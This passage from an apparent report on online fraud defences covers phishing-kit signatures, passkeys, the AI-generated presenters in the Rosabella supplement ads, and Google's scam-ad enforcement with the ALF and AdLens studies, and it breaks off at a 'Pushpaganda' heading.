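Defenders can also write signatures for the page instead of its address. Pages made from the same kit tend to share file names, scripts and other traces, so a signature for a popular kit can catch pages on domains that nobody has reported, just as a signature for the Mutation Engine caught every virus that used it. Earlier researchers grouped kits into families by their unusual file names, and *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* looks for features that many kits reuse.

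A phisher who asks a language model to rewrite the code for each page removes these shared traces. But the page must still look like the company it imitates and be hosted somewhere. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one phishing address, looks for hosting, certificates and registration details shared by the rest of the campaign, and writes blocking rules from them. Its rules covered a median of 100% of the known addresses in a campaign. They also matched 77,391 addresses that were not in the original data, and 80.5% of these were later flagged by at least one of 90 security products.

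The system matched none of the most popular websites, but this is a weak test for false positives because innocent sites that share cheap hosting with phishers are usually too small to be among them. A phisher can also spread a campaign over several hosts and registrars, though this takes more work and money than rewriting the pages.

Other systems judge a page by its purpose. Kaur and colleagues built one that uses two small AI models to explore a site as a human investigator would. On a page offering a free backpack in the name of a sporting goods chain, it found that the profile names of satisfied winners could not be clicked and that the 15-minute countdown restarted whenever it ran out. It then filled in the survey with invented details until the site asked for a credit card.

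A typical investigation took 44 seconds. In the October test, 12 of the 4,054 sites the system flagged were false alarms. The team also checked 2,000 of the sites the system had passed and found one scam. At that rate the system would have missed about 270 scams in the whole test, although a single case is a poor basis for an estimate. A detector that used only the web address found 19% of the same kinds of scam. Changing the wording or the code doesn't help a scammer against a system like this, because the page still has to ask for the card or the password. Cloaking could still help, because it can keep the scam page from the system.

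### A campaign with AI-written code

Microsoft's *AI vs AI detecting an AI obfuscated phishing campaign* (2025) describes a real example of rewritten code. On August 18, 2025, the company detected phishing emails that came from a small business's hijacked account and appeared to share a document. The attachment's name suggested a six-page PDF, but it was an SVG file, an image format that can contain scripts. Opening it sent the user to a page with a CAPTCHA, which would very probably have led to a fake login page if Microsoft had not already blocked the campaign.

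Attackers usually hide such a script with encryption, but this one hid its instructions in a long string of business words such as "revenue", "operations" and "shares", which it translated back into code. The file also contained a fully transparent chart of business results, so that somebody glancing at the source would take it for a company report.

Microsoft used its AI tool, Security Copilot, to assess whether a model had written the code, and the tool rated this highly likely. The stated reasons included long descriptive names with random endings, formal comments that explained very little, and a structure far more elaborate than the task needed. This is one AI system's judgment, and Microsoft says only that the attacker likely used AI.

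The disguise did not matter much, because the filter relied on other signals:

- The sender and the visible recipient were the same address, with the real targets hidden in the blind copy field.
- The attachment was an SVG file with a name that imitated a PDF.
- The link led to a domain that Microsoft already associated with phishing.
- The file contained disguised code, whatever the code did.
- The phishing site tracked visitors and collected details of their browsers, as sites that show different content to different people often do.

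Microsoft argues that AI does not change these signals. That is true of this campaign, which was small and aimed mainly at organizations in the United States, but some of the signals are easier to replace than others. The attacker could easily have changed the file name and the address fields, and could have registered a new domain for a few dollars. Giving up the disguise or the visitor tracking would have been harder, because the attacker needed both to hide from scanners. Microsoft sells the filter and could report only a campaign it noticed, so the case doesn't show how many similar campaigns got through.

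### How a passkey ties a login to a site

After this campaign, Microsoft's recommendations included login methods that resist phishing. The most widely available is the passkey, a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces the password. When a customer creates a passkey at bank.example, their phone or computer generates a private key and a matching public key for that domain only. The bank stores the public key, while the private key stays on the device or in a password manager that copies it to the customer's other devices. As with DKIM signatures in email, the public key can check a signature but cannot produce one.

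A login then takes five steps:

1. The bank sends the browser a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
2. The browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the domain of the page the customer is on.
3. The customer approves the login with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN, which the device checks itself and does not send to the bank.
4. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the address of the page. The device signs a hash of this record, together with a hash of the domain the passkey belongs to.
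5. The bank checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the record contains the right challenge and its own address.

If the customer follows a link to a perfect copy of the page, hosted at bank-login.example, the browser looks for a passkey for that domain and finds none. If the copy requests the passkey for bank.example instead, the browser blocks the request, because a page may request passkeys only for its own domain or a parent domain.

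Some kits relay the login as it happens. The phisher opens the real bank's login page, passes the bank's requests to the victim, and passes the answers back. This defeats codes sent by text message, because the victim types a valid code into the fake page and the phisher uses it within seconds. With a passkey, the phisher can relay the bank's challenge, but the browser won't use the passkey on the wrong domain. Even if a faulty browser did sign, the signed record would contain the fake address, bank-login.example, and the bank would reject it. If the phisher corrected the address, the signature would no longer be valid.

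A passkey works only at the real site's address, so it protects the first visitor to a new phishing page as well as the thousandth. A blocklist can't protect anyone until it includes the fake address. The passkey's protection also doesn't depend on how convincing the fake page is, whether a model wrote its code, or whether the customer notices anything wrong.

### Passkeys in the field

The best field evidence concerns physical security keys, small devices that, like passkeys, tie a login to a domain. In 2018 Google said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. In a study of real attempts to take over its users' accounts, which Google published in 2019, codes sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Prompts on the user's phone blocked 99% of bulk attacks and 90%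 of targeted ones. No user who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. People who choose security keys are probably more careful than average, so the comparison somewhat overstates the keys' advantage.

In August 2022, Cloudflare reported that at least 76 of its employees had received text messages within a minute that linked to a copy of the company's login page. The phishers had registered the domain less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring of new domains to detect it. Three employees entered their passwords. The phishers tried the passwords but could not log in, because every login also required a security key. The communications company Twilio faced a similar attack at about the same time and suffered a breach.

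### Fallback logins, account recovery and stolen sessions

Passkeys' protection against phishing depends on the site accepting no weaker login method. Many sites that offer passkeys also accept a password and a texted code, for customers who have an old device or have forgotten how they signed up. A phishing page can leave out the passkey button or tell the visitor that passkeys are temporarily unavailable. A visitor who then types a password is no better protected than someone without a passkey. For this reason, Google's result applies to users who relied exclusively on security keys, and Cloudflare's employees had no other way to log in.

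People also lose their phones, so every site needs a way to let them back in. If a link sent by email is enough, an attacker who controls the email account can get in without the passkey. Company employees often regain access through a help desk. In August 2023 the login provider Okta warned that callers had been persuading its customers' support staff to reset all the login methods of employees with extensive access. Generative models have made it easy to imitate an employee's voice, so help desks need to check callers in some other way. Copying passkeys between devices makes losing a device less of a problem, but the account that does the copying then needs equally strong protection.

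After login, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a small file that proves the user has already logged in. Malware on the victim's computer can copy the cookie, and the thief can then continue the session without the passkey. Shorter sessions limit the damage but make people log in more often. Chrome has a feature that ties a session to a key on the device, so that a copied cookie soon stops working elsewhere, but sites have to add support for it.

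Passkeys also protect only logins. More than three quarters of the scam sites that Kaur and colleagues found in October 2026 were not trying to steal login details. The fake backpack giveaway asked for a name, an address and a credit card number, and passkeys do not stop a visitor from typing those in.

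## AI-generated presenters selling supplements

A supplement seller can use a misleading video to sell a real product through a large marketplace, without needing a fake shop or a stolen password. Such videos have long used fake medical approval. Media Matters, a US media watchdog, describes accounts that promoted weight-loss products with stock photos of doctors, or with one recycled clip of a doctor nodding and smiling. In 2023, a network of merchants on TikTok Shop, TikTok's in-app marketplace, began using deepfake doctors who nodded but did not speak. Current video generators can make a presenter of any age deliver any script.

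### How creators made the Rosabella videos

AI-generated presenters have promoted the supplement brand Rosabella in hundreds of TikTok videos, 404 Media reported in *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* (2026). Ambrosia Brands owns Rosabella, whose products include moringa capsules and beetroot powder. Independent creators made many of the videos and earned a commission on each sale through their links, like the affiliates who once sent spam for online pharmacies.

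Harry Chang, from New Zealand, demonstrated on YouTube how he makes videos that sell supplements. He copied a script from an account called liverboosthub11 and edited it so that the supplement sounded like a traditional remedy from Asia or Africa. With Google's video generator Veo 3, he made a woman in a surgical mask who points up at a second woman speaking on a stage. He made the speaker with an avatar tool, HeyGen, and gave her one of several voices he had already created with the voice generator ElevenLabs. The video drew 1.3 million views, and according to the title of his tutorial, he earned $67,420 from it.

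In another tutorial, Chang recommends "elderly health" products and presenters who look old. He says older speakers seem wiser and buyers relate to people their own age. Other Rosabella videos show doctors in white coats.

Luca Washenko, whom 404 Media identifies as Rosabella's founder, said in a recruiting video that creators had received over $400,000 in the previous month. MNY Ventures, which Washenko lists on LinkedIn as a company he founded, advertised for an editor to make "10 high-quality AI videos per day, following our preset scripts and styles". The listing required the videos to be compliant.

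The New York Times found similar presenters at many other brands in its video investigation *The Fake Influencers Selling Wellness on Your Feed*, published on July 21, 2026 (McEvoy, 2026, *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation*). The reporters reviewed hundreds of ads with generated doctors, healers and influencers. Many of the ads appeared to target older women. Harvin Kaur's *Your Wife Won't Recognise You*, which reproduces the investigation's text, describes fake diplomas on the walls of fake offices and a claim that an herbal supplement worked better than medication for kidney disease. A Chinese agency with 40 employees told the Times that it made about 1,200 AI videos a day at about $10 each, for products from supplements to toys.

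At that price, a creator earning, say, $8 a bottle in commission would recover the cost of a video with two sales. A seller who pays only commissions spends nothing on videos that fail. If a platform removes a video, the seller loses its future sales but doesn't have to pay for a replacement.

### Humann's allegations and Ambrosia's reply

Humann, which sells a competing beet supplement, sued Ambrosia in February 2026. It alleges that Ambrosia used a private Discord channel to coach creators in making AI ads, that all or nearly all of the doctors in them were fictitious, and that the health claims were unfounded. It also says the videos undermined public confidence in other companies' beet products. One example it cites is a June 14, 2025 post by an account called poormaninla, which showed a doctor in a white coat praising Ambrosia's products.

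Ambrosia replied in court that Humann had alleged no facts plausibly showing that the company "induced or materially contributed to" what the creators did. Rosabella had told 404 Media for an earlier article that it did not use AI-generated accounts to promote its products on any platform. It later said it had no active affiliate program.

The job listing and Washenko's videos are hard to reconcile with Rosabella's denial, and the news outlet 404 Media found an extremely close connection between the brand and the creators. Its article reports no court ruling, and 404 Media said it was unclear whether the marketing was illegal or whether a competitor could win a suit over it.

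If a seller is responsible for its affiliates' claims, one legal action can cover hundreds of videos. In a 2025 case, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, held a brand responsible for an influencer's claims because of their "longstanding relationship", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The influencer had received free products but had no formal arrangement with the brand. Experts consulted by Stern (2026) in *When the influencer isn't real* say that brands are equally responsible for truthful endorsements when the spokesperson is synthetic.

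### What a list would have caught

Much of what viewers saw in the Rosabella videos changed from one to the next, while the business behind them stayed the same:

| Element | In the Rosabella videos | What a block on one item would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Face | new ones on request | other videos with the same face |
| Voice | chosen from a saved list | every video with that voice |
| Script | copied and edited, or preset | close copies, but not rewrites |
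| Account | many, run by different creators | one account's videos |
| Product | a few supplements | sales from every video that links to it |
| Seller | Ambrosia Brands | sales of all its products on that marketplace |
| Commission payments | through TikTok Shop | the creator's income from all videos paid through that account |
| Marketplace | TikTok Shop | nothing, but TikTok can block the three items above |

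Some supplement sellers reuse AI-generated faces and voices. Media Matters found the same generated people on different accounts under different identities, including one who claimed to be a doctor on one account and the sister of the actress Zendaya's stunt double on another. The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements on social media* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes Spanish-language Rosabella posts in which naturopaths and nutritionists had different faces but the same voice. A list of known faces or voices would have caught some of these videos, but the creators had little reason to avoid reusing faces and voices. With such a list in place, they could generate a new face each time or use no human face. *The new frontier for ads is racist cartoon AI musical microdrama* (Andrew, 2026) describes a commercial for herbal supplements in which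 a cartoon landscaper sings.

A face list should work better against deepfakes of real experts, because the endorsement depends on that expert's face. Full Fact's *Revealed* found academics and well-known doctors in such videos, many of which linked to products from one company, Wellness Nest. The links alone do not show who made the videos. A platform that matched these faces would also have to tell the fakes from the experts' real interviews.

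Defenders can also match scripts, as long as creators copy them. Reset Tech (2024), a research group, found the question "Why are the pharmacies silent?" in thousands of Facebook supplement ads. A signature with that sentence would have matched every ad that used the same wording, but advertisers also translated it, so defenders would have needed a signature for each language. An approximate text match would probably have linked Chang's script to the one he copied, but a language model can rewrite a script as easily as a spam message. The health claim is harder to remove, since an ad that promises nothing sells less. A classifier could look for claims to cure a disease. It would also flag human influencers who make the same claims, which may be right if the claims are false.

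Removing accounts did little in another case. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Pro-North Korean TikToks Are Also Bizarre Ads for Supplements* describes slideshows that praised life in North Korea and ended with a picture of an anti-aging supplement. TikTok deleted the first account after a reporter sent it to the company. Several days later, the reporter found another account advertising the same supplement with dozens of similar slideshows, one of which had more than 3 million views. A reader described them as the same slides with selfies of different people. TikTok deleted that account too after the reporter asked about it. It isn't clear whether the supplement's maker was involved in the posts.

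The Rosabella creators hardly had to evade anything. Most of the videos in Humann's complaint were still online when 404 Media published its article. The poormaninla account was also still online, more than seven months after the post that Humann cites. The faces probably varied mostly because many creators were looking for a presenter who sells. Timothy Caulfield, a health law researcher quoted in The Star, says that AI lets brands try a huge variety of avatars cheaply until one works.

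### One product under many names

A brand name is also becoming cheap to replace. Josemaria Silvestrini, who sells a supplement called Modern Antidote through AI avatars, used AI to design its logo, packaging and website. He told the Times that this saved him tens of thousands of dollars and months of work compared with his first business. He still had to hire a laboratory in California to help make the product.

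In August 2025, the marketing news site PPC Land reported on YouTube creator Charles White Jr.'s investigation of AI ads for robotic plush toys and supplements. He found several websites selling identical products under different brand names, each with its own generated images. The goods cost $1 to $10 wholesale, and a supplier shipped them directly to buyers, so the advertisers held no stock. ZedCash did something similar with its herbal brands in 2010, but image generators didn't exist then, and it paid for the design of each shop. Blocking one brand name leaves the others on sale. The shared supplier is harder to replace, but it may also supply honest shops.

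*Fake gifts, real losses as AI ads proliferate* (2026), an AFP report published by ChinaTechNews, describes AI ads for heated robes, advent calendars and other holiday gifts. Similar robes appeared in ads from more than one seller, and some ads falsely suggested that H&M stocked them. Tia Evans spent more than $200 on four robes from a shop whose website soon went offline. Christina Inge, a digital media expert, told AFP that sellers test "hundreds of ad variations" to find an audience. The report doesn't establish that the robes came from one supplier, and buyers can't easily check.

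Buyers can dispute the payment. Michelle Richard ordered a robe that did not ship and got reliable tracking information only after reporting the purchase to her credit card company. Maggie McGaugh, who buys such products to expose them, mostly orders through the marketplace Temu because it refunds items that don't arrive. A refund or card dispute costs the seller money whatever the shop is called, but a buyer who receives a poor-quality robe has a weaker case than one who receives nothing.

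### Suing the seller

A false-advertising suit targets the company selling the supplement, so the company can't avoid it by switching presenters or accounts. A competitor like Humann has the money and motive to sue. But these cases are slow and can fail before a court considers the evidence. In *Novo v. Zealthy* (2026), a federal judge in the Southern District of New York dismissed a false-advertising suit filed the year before.

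The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act without a competitor's involvement. The FTC's *Amare Complaint* alleges that the supplement company Amare made false or unsupported claims about depression, anxiety and ADHD, both directly and through "brand partners" on social media. This treats the seller as responsible for what its promoters say. The FTC's *TruHeight Complaint* concerns a company that had sold supplements for children's growth since 2020 and earned millions of dollars from them. The final order came in mid-2026, according to Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026), about six years after sales began. That is a very long exposure window by the standard of a phishing blocklist. But unlike removing a video, an order can affect every later ad from the same company.

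Anonymous sellers are a bigger problem for this kind of lawsuit. The Times reported that many online-only supplement brands belong to anonymous limited liability companies, so a plaintiff may have trouble finding the owner, who may also be able to start another company. A suit against the platform avoids that problem. MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Huckabee Suit Over Fake CBD Endorsements* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a federal judge allowed Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, to proceed with a case against Meta over Facebook ads that falsely showed him endorsing CBD gummies. The decision does not settle whether Meta is liable.

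### Recalling the product

The strongest action against Rosabella was a product recall unrelated to its ads. On February 13, 2026, Ambrosia recalled moringa capsules after an outbreak of drug-resistant Salmonella. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recommended recalling all the moringa capsules, but the company agreed to recall only certain lots. FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Extensively Drug-Resistant Salmonella* (2026) lists 52 lot codes, which work as a blocklist of bottles. The recalled lots totaled 1,224,208 units, according to RegDataLab (2026), which republishes recall records. The recall applied wherever the bottles were sold, including TikTok Shop, Amazon, eBay, Shein, Etsy and the brand's own website.

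Laboratory and interview evidence established the contamination, but the advertising allegations remain in dispute. *Investigation Update* (2026), from the CDC, the US public health agency, counted ten patients aged 61 to 78, three of whom went to hospital. Chang recommends targeting that age group, but the CDC did not report whether the patients had seen any of the videos. All the known illnesses began at least five weeks before the recall, so the case count can't show how many illnesses the recall prevented. The CDC says the recalled capsules should no longer be on sale.

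The recall didn't stop the marketing of other products. Ambrosia Brands said that the recall affected none of its other supplements and that it had stopped buying from the supplier of the moringa powder. The beetroot products in Humann's lawsuit could therefore stay on sale, and a safe supplement with false advertising would not have triggered a recall.

### Removing ads and labeling presenters

Platforms mostly act on individual posts, which can leave the operations behind them running. TikTok told the Times that it bans accounts that make misleading health claims, yet the reporters found examples on TikTok and Meta's platforms that the companies removed only after seeing them. Engadget's *Facebook scammers want you to think Elon Musk can cure diabetes* found that many fake medical ads disappeared within a day or two, while many of the pages behind them stayed active. In Australia, ABC's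 *Scammers are using a fake, AI-generated Dr Karl to sell health pills* (2024) reported that new versions appeared soon after Meta removed the old ones. These reports cover selected cases and give no overall removal rate.

Disclosure rules also act on the video. New York passed the first US law that explicitly requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", effective June 2026. It applies to the people who make the ads, unlike rules that cover only AI companies and platforms. Silvestrini, whose Amish avatar had no AI label on her account in March, said he was working with lawyers to comply. An identifiable seller like him can add a label and keep selling the same product, while an anonymous seller has less reason to add one. TikTok labeled some Rosabella videos as AI-generated but missed others that probably were. Viewers who see a label learn that the doctor is not real, but not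 whether the supplement works.

The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a supplement industry group, responded to the Times investigation by calling for stronger enforcement, the removal of bad actors from marketplaces and a mandatory FDA product registry. If marketplaces refused unregistered products, a seller offering the same capsule under five brands would have to register all five. Regulators could then link the brands if the registry recorded the real owner and the manufacturer.

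## Google's enforcement against scam ads

Google has more information about an ad than a mail filter has about an email. Before an ad runs, Google has the ad's text and images, the page it links to, the account that submitted it and the payer's billing details. It can therefore refuse a single ad, every ad that links to a certain domain, or every ad from one advertiser. The choice affects what a scammer has to replace afterward and who else is harmed if Google makes a mistake.

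### From accounts to ads

The 2025 figures below come from Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, and those for earlier years come from PPC Land. The last row is the first row divided by the second.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads blocked or removed | 5.5 billion | 5.1 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Advertiser accounts suspended | 12.7 million | 39.2 million | 24.9 million |
| Ads blocked or removed per suspended account | 433 | 130 | 333 |

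In 2025, Google linked 602 million of the ads and 4 million of the accounts to scams. The other ads broke rules on matters such as trademarks, copyright and gambling.

Google blocked 63% more ads in 2025 than in 2024 but suspended 36% fewer accounts. In India, blocked ads nearly doubled to 483.7 million while suspensions fell from 2.9 million to 1.7 million, according to TechCrunch's *Google is now targeting bad ads over bad actors*. Keerat Sharma, who runs ads privacy and safety at Google, told reporters that the company had moved to more targeted enforcement using AI. However, 2024 was an unusual year, and Google still suspended almost twice as many accounts in 2025 as in 2023.

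Google's explanation is that its enforcement has become more accurate. It says its Gemini models assess the intent behind an ad, whereas older systems looked for keywords, and that this cut wrongful suspensions by 80% in 2025. A wrongful suspension takes all of a company's ads offline, and appeals used to take days or weeks. Google also says it stopped over 99% of violating ads before anyone saw them. By the end of 2025, it was checking most new Responsive Search Ads, the main format for ads in search results, as soon as advertisers submitted them.

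Google suspended 14.3 million fewer accounts in 2025 than in 2024, and fewer mistakes probably explain only part of that fall. Google says it cut wrongful suspensions by 80% but doesn't say how many there were. The cut would explain the whole fall only if about 17.9 million of the 2024 suspensions, or 46%, were mistakes. The rest of the fall could mean that fewer scammers opened accounts, or that Google left more of their accounts open.

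### What a blocked ad costs the scammer

If Google blocks a scam ad but leaves the account open, the scammer can submit another. Suppose each new variant independently has a 1% chance of getting past the filter. With 100 variants, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 300, it is 95%. If Google instead closed the account after five blocked ads, each account would have about a 5% chance of getting an ad through, and the scammer would need about 20 accounts to get one ad shown. At $50 per account, that would cost about $1,000, not including click charges.

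In practice, variants of a scam ad don't have independent chances of passing review, since a model that recognizes the scam in one version will probably recognize it in the next. But Google researchers Wallace and Dogra (2024) write in *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* that bad advertisers exploit inconsistent reviews by making several similar ads in the hope that some will pass. In 2025 Google blocked or removed about 150 scam ads for every account it suspended over scams. The published totals don't show how many of those ads came from accounts that are still open.

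Malwarebytes' *Repeat offenders drive bulk of tech support scams via Google Ads* (2024) describes one advertiser account behind more than 30 incidents in about three months, with ads that led to fake customer support for well-known brands. Malwarebytes, which sells security software, had reported many such ads to Google and kept finding the same accounts. Google suspended more accounts that year than in 2023 or 2025, so a high number of suspensions doesn't guarantee that Google closes the right ones.

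### What removal counts leave out

The *2025 Ads Safety Report* gives Google's 99% figure once as a share of the 8.3 billion ads that Google blocked or removed, and once as a share of all ads that violated its policies. Calculating the second share requires knowing how many violating ads Google missed.

The share of violating ads that Google stops before they run can be much higher among the ads it catches than among all violating ads. Suppose advertisers submit 200 violating ads, and Google stops 99 before they run, removes one later and never notices the other 100. Those 99 are 99% of the ads it caught but only 49.5% of all the violating ads. The share among caught ads still implies that at most about 83 million of the ads Google caught in 2025 had already started running, but it doesn't show how many violating ads are still running.

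A rising count of blocked ads is also hard to interpret. If scammers use a model to submit ten times as many variants and Google blocks all the extra ones, the count of blocked scam ads rises about tenfold and viewers are no safer. The count also depends on how Google classifies ads. Google restricts some ads, allowing them only under certain conditions, and the number of restricted ads fell from 9.1 billion in 2024 to 4.8 billion in 2025. PPC Land suspects that Google now blocks some ads it would previously have restricted, though Google hasn't confirmed this. Blocked and restricted ads together fell by about 8%, from 14.2 billion to 13.1 billion.

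Estimating what Google misses requires sampling the ads that people see. *Exploring Malvertising Driven by Brand Impersonation in Search Engine Ads* (Dekker, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used a program to search for 605 brands together with words such as "login" and "support" over 24 days. It collected 52,000 ads, and six automated checks flagged 7.9% of them as abusive.

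In 3,781 of the 4,160 flagged ads, someone had bought an ad on a brand's name to earn a commission on customers already looking for that brand. These ads cost the brand money but usually take customers where they wanted to go, so they are not scams in the usual sense. The other 379 ads, about 0.7% of the sample, included phishing pages and fake support lines. An earlier study that Dekker cites found 513 malicious ads among 10,000 search ads, about 5%, but it covered only 50 well-known brands. Such estimates depend heavily on which searches the researchers run and what they count as abuse, and neither study covers Google's ads as a whole.

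Counting ads also gives an ad that nobody sees the same weight as one at the top of a popular search. *ScamWorld* (2026), a study of how AI agents cope with online fraud, describes a search for a TV on wheels in which the top sponsored result led to a fake shop of the supermarket chain ALDI. The ad's landing page redirected visitors to a throwaway .shop domain after about a second. Google's AI-generated search summary correctly stated that ALDI did not sell such a TV.

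### Models that judge the whole advertiser

A keyword rule checks one ad at a time and has the same weaknesses as the text patterns for the parcel message. Even a careful person who sees only the ad can misjudge it, because a licensed investment firm and a fraud that imitates it may use nearly the same words. The two are more likely to differ in the age of their accounts, their payment history and their other ads.

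Google's ALF (Advertiser Large Foundation model) uses all of these. In *ALF*, Rajagopalan, Vronsky and colleagues (2025), who built the model at Google, give the example of a new account that advertises a famous brand and has had one card payment declined. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, but together they strongly suggest fraud.

ALF uses a daily snapshot of each advertiser that contains account data, such as age and billing details, along with ad texts, images, videos and landing pages. Other models first convert each text, image or video into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for items with similar content. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then combines the embeddings with the account data, so it can learn which combinations are suspicious.

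An advertiser may have a huge number of ads, and some scammers hide a few bad ones among many innocent ones. ALF therefore examines a selection, which may include typical, unusual and randomly chosen ads. Rajagopalan and colleagues do not disclose how many ads it picks or by what criteria, because scammers could use that information.

The team first trained ALF on more than 100 million snapshots, without labels showing which advertisers were bad. ALF learned to restore partly scrambled snapshots and to match each one with its original. The team then trained it to recognize violations of particular policies. For each policy, ALF estimates the probability of a violation, which other systems can use to decide, for example, whether to suspend the account or ask for identification. The estimate is one signal in a process that also includes human review and appeals.

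The researchers compared ALF with Google's previous model on three unnamed financial abuse policies. Precision is the share of flagged advertisers who broke the policy, and recall is the share of violators that the model flagged.

| Policy | Precision, old model | Precision, ALF | Recall, old model | Recall, ALF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.3% | 99.8% | 85.7% | 92.4% |
| B | 80% | 88% | 35% | 37% |
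| C | 99.2% | 99.5% | 21% | 64% |

Out of 1,000 advertisers who break policy C, ALF would catch 640 instead of 210, and it would wrongly flag about three honest advertisers instead of two. Policy B is much harder, and ALF would catch 370 of 1,000 violators while wrongly flagging about 50 honest advertisers. These catch rates cover only the violators in Google's data, which presumably leaves out scammers Google never identified.

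The team also tested versions of ALF given only part of the information. The scores below combine precision and recall, and a perfect model would score 1.

| Information available | Financial fraud, such as stolen cards | Harm to users, such as phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Account data only | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Ads and landing pages only | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Account data contributed the most to detection, even for phishing. This helps defenders because a generative model can't make an account older.

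A scammer can get an old account by stealing one. AdExchanger reported that hijackers took over the Google Ads accounts of people who manage campaigns for several brands. They chose accounts with large budgets, where new campaigns would be hard to notice, and spent the owners' money on more of the ads that had spread their malware. Such an account has a long and respectable history, and ALF may be slow to notice the change of control because it judges one snapshot at a time. The ALF paper leaves changes over time to future work.

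### AdLens

Researchers at New York University and Radboud University in the Netherlands used their system, AdLens, to search the Ads Transparency Center, Google's public archive of ads, for bad ads that Google had let through. According to Antipov (2026), in *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов*, a report for the Russian security site SecurityLab, they collected 188,834 ads for software, phone utilities and computer hardware. Removing exact text duplicates left 112,761.

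AdLens has two stages. In the first, an embedding model ranks the ads by their similarity to known scam templates. This takes little compute and leaves only the most suspicious ads for the slower second stage. In that stage, two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, classify each ad separately, and a third, Gemma 4, decides when they disagree. Google makes the embedding model and both Gemma models, and anyone can download them.

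The researchers looked for three kinds of bad ad:

| Kind of ad | Example | Ads found | Views in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scareware, which frightens people with invented threats | "Your phone has been severely damaged by 33 types of viruses" | 238 | over 16 million |
| False claims | an app that finds anyone's phone from its number | 3,346 | about 89.9 million |
| Ads that hide their purpose or the advertiser | only a button marked "Continue" | 258 | 1.6 million for one French ad |

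Together they make up about 3.4% of the distinct ads. This isn't Google's overall error rate, because the team chose a field known for scams and used language models to judge the ads. AdLens probably also missed some bad ads, since its first stage looks for resemblance to known scams. It does poorly on ads without text and cannot read Cyrillic or Arabic script in images.

Many of these advertisers hardly needed to vary their ads. The most viewed ad with a false claim had run for more than two years and collected 14.5 million views, according to Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported*. One advertiser ran 90 of the flagged ads, and all its ads together had more than a billion views.

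The team then reported more than 20 of the ads through Google's "Report this ad" button, using an account in the European Union, where Google tells users its decisions. Google judged that most of the ads broke no rules. It agreed that some did, but several of those were still visible a week later. Google replied that it could not review one scareware ad, which was still online and collecting views.

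This was a small test, and Google may read its policies more narrowly than the researchers do. But it gives some context for Google's claim, in *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*, that it acted on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024. Google doesn't say how many reports it received, so even if this is a real improvement, most reports could still have had no effect.

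### One domain, 42 ads

In one case, the AdLens team found 42 ads linking to a domain that belonged to TamperedChef, a malware campaign. Shetty traced the campaign for the security company Sophos in *TamperedChef serves bad ads, with infostealers as the main course*. The campaign had used Google Ads to promote a PDF editor that looked legitimate but secretly installed a program that steals data. The AdLens team reported one of the 42 ads, which was for a PDF tool. Google removed that ad, and the other 41 kept running.

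| What Google blocks | Effect in this case | What the scammer needs next | Who else may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported ad | 1 of 42 ads stops | another ad, at almost no cost | hardly anyone |
| The domain | all 42 stop | another domain, often for a few dollars | honest advertisers who share the site |
| The account | all its ads stop, whatever they link to | a new, rented or stolen account | the owner, if the account was stolen |

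It isn't clear whether one account placed all 42 ads, so closing the account behind the reported ad might have stopped anywhere from one to all 42.

Ritik Roongta, one of the NYU researchers, told Help Net Security that the team had asked Google for a way to report malicious addresses so that Google could block all ads leading to them, but had received no answer. He added that Google would have to update a domain blocklist constantly because the advertisers use many registrars and change addresses often. Google's Safe Browsing list would not be enough, since it missed most of the scam sites that Kaur and colleagues found, even with Chrome's strongest protection setting on.

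Blocking domains doesn't stop scam ads that link to legitimate sites. Dekker found fake support ads that led to the real websites of Facebook and Microsoft. In one, the scammer had put a phone number into the address of a Facebook search, so the number appeared on Facebook's own results page. In another, the number was in the name of a user profile on Microsoft's site. Google can't refuse all ads that link to Facebook, so it has to find the phone number or the advertiser. Closing the advertiser's account is less effective if the scammer can rent another, and Dekker found people offering access to verified accounts.

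When a report of a malicious ad is confirmed, Google could use the ad to find its domain, the other ads that link there, the accounts that placed them and the other domains those accounts use. AdLens found the 41 remaining ads from the public archive alone, and Google also has the billing details. The search would need some care, because a hijacked account or a shared website could lead to innocent advertisers.

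### The price of a second look

Roongta's figures show how little such screening costs. The team rented a server for $96 and a graphics processor for $1.57 an hour, and the language models needed less than 12 hours. The total is therefore at most

$96 + 12 × $1.57 = $114.84.

The total works out to about 0.06 cents per ad across 188,834 ads, or 61 cents per thousand. The graphics processor alone cost about 0.01 cents per ad. AdLens cost about 3 cents for each bad ad it found. These figures exclude the researchers' pay for the year they spent building the system and the cost of checking its verdicts by hand.

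At 0.06 cents each, screening ten billion ads would cost about $6 million. Newsday, citing the research firm Emarketer, put Google's net ad revenue in 2025 at more than $200 billion. Computing cost is therefore unlikely to be holding Google back. Mistakes are a more serious obstacle. If a second check wrongly rejected one ad in a thousand, it would make ten million mistakes across ten billion ads, and each one could bring a complaint from a paying customer.

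Better information about advertisers can reduce wrongful flags. Wallace and Dogra had a language model judge a profile built from each advertiser's ads, domains and targeting. This cut the share of wrongly flagged advertisers by 65% while catching about as many violators as before.

### Pushpaganda

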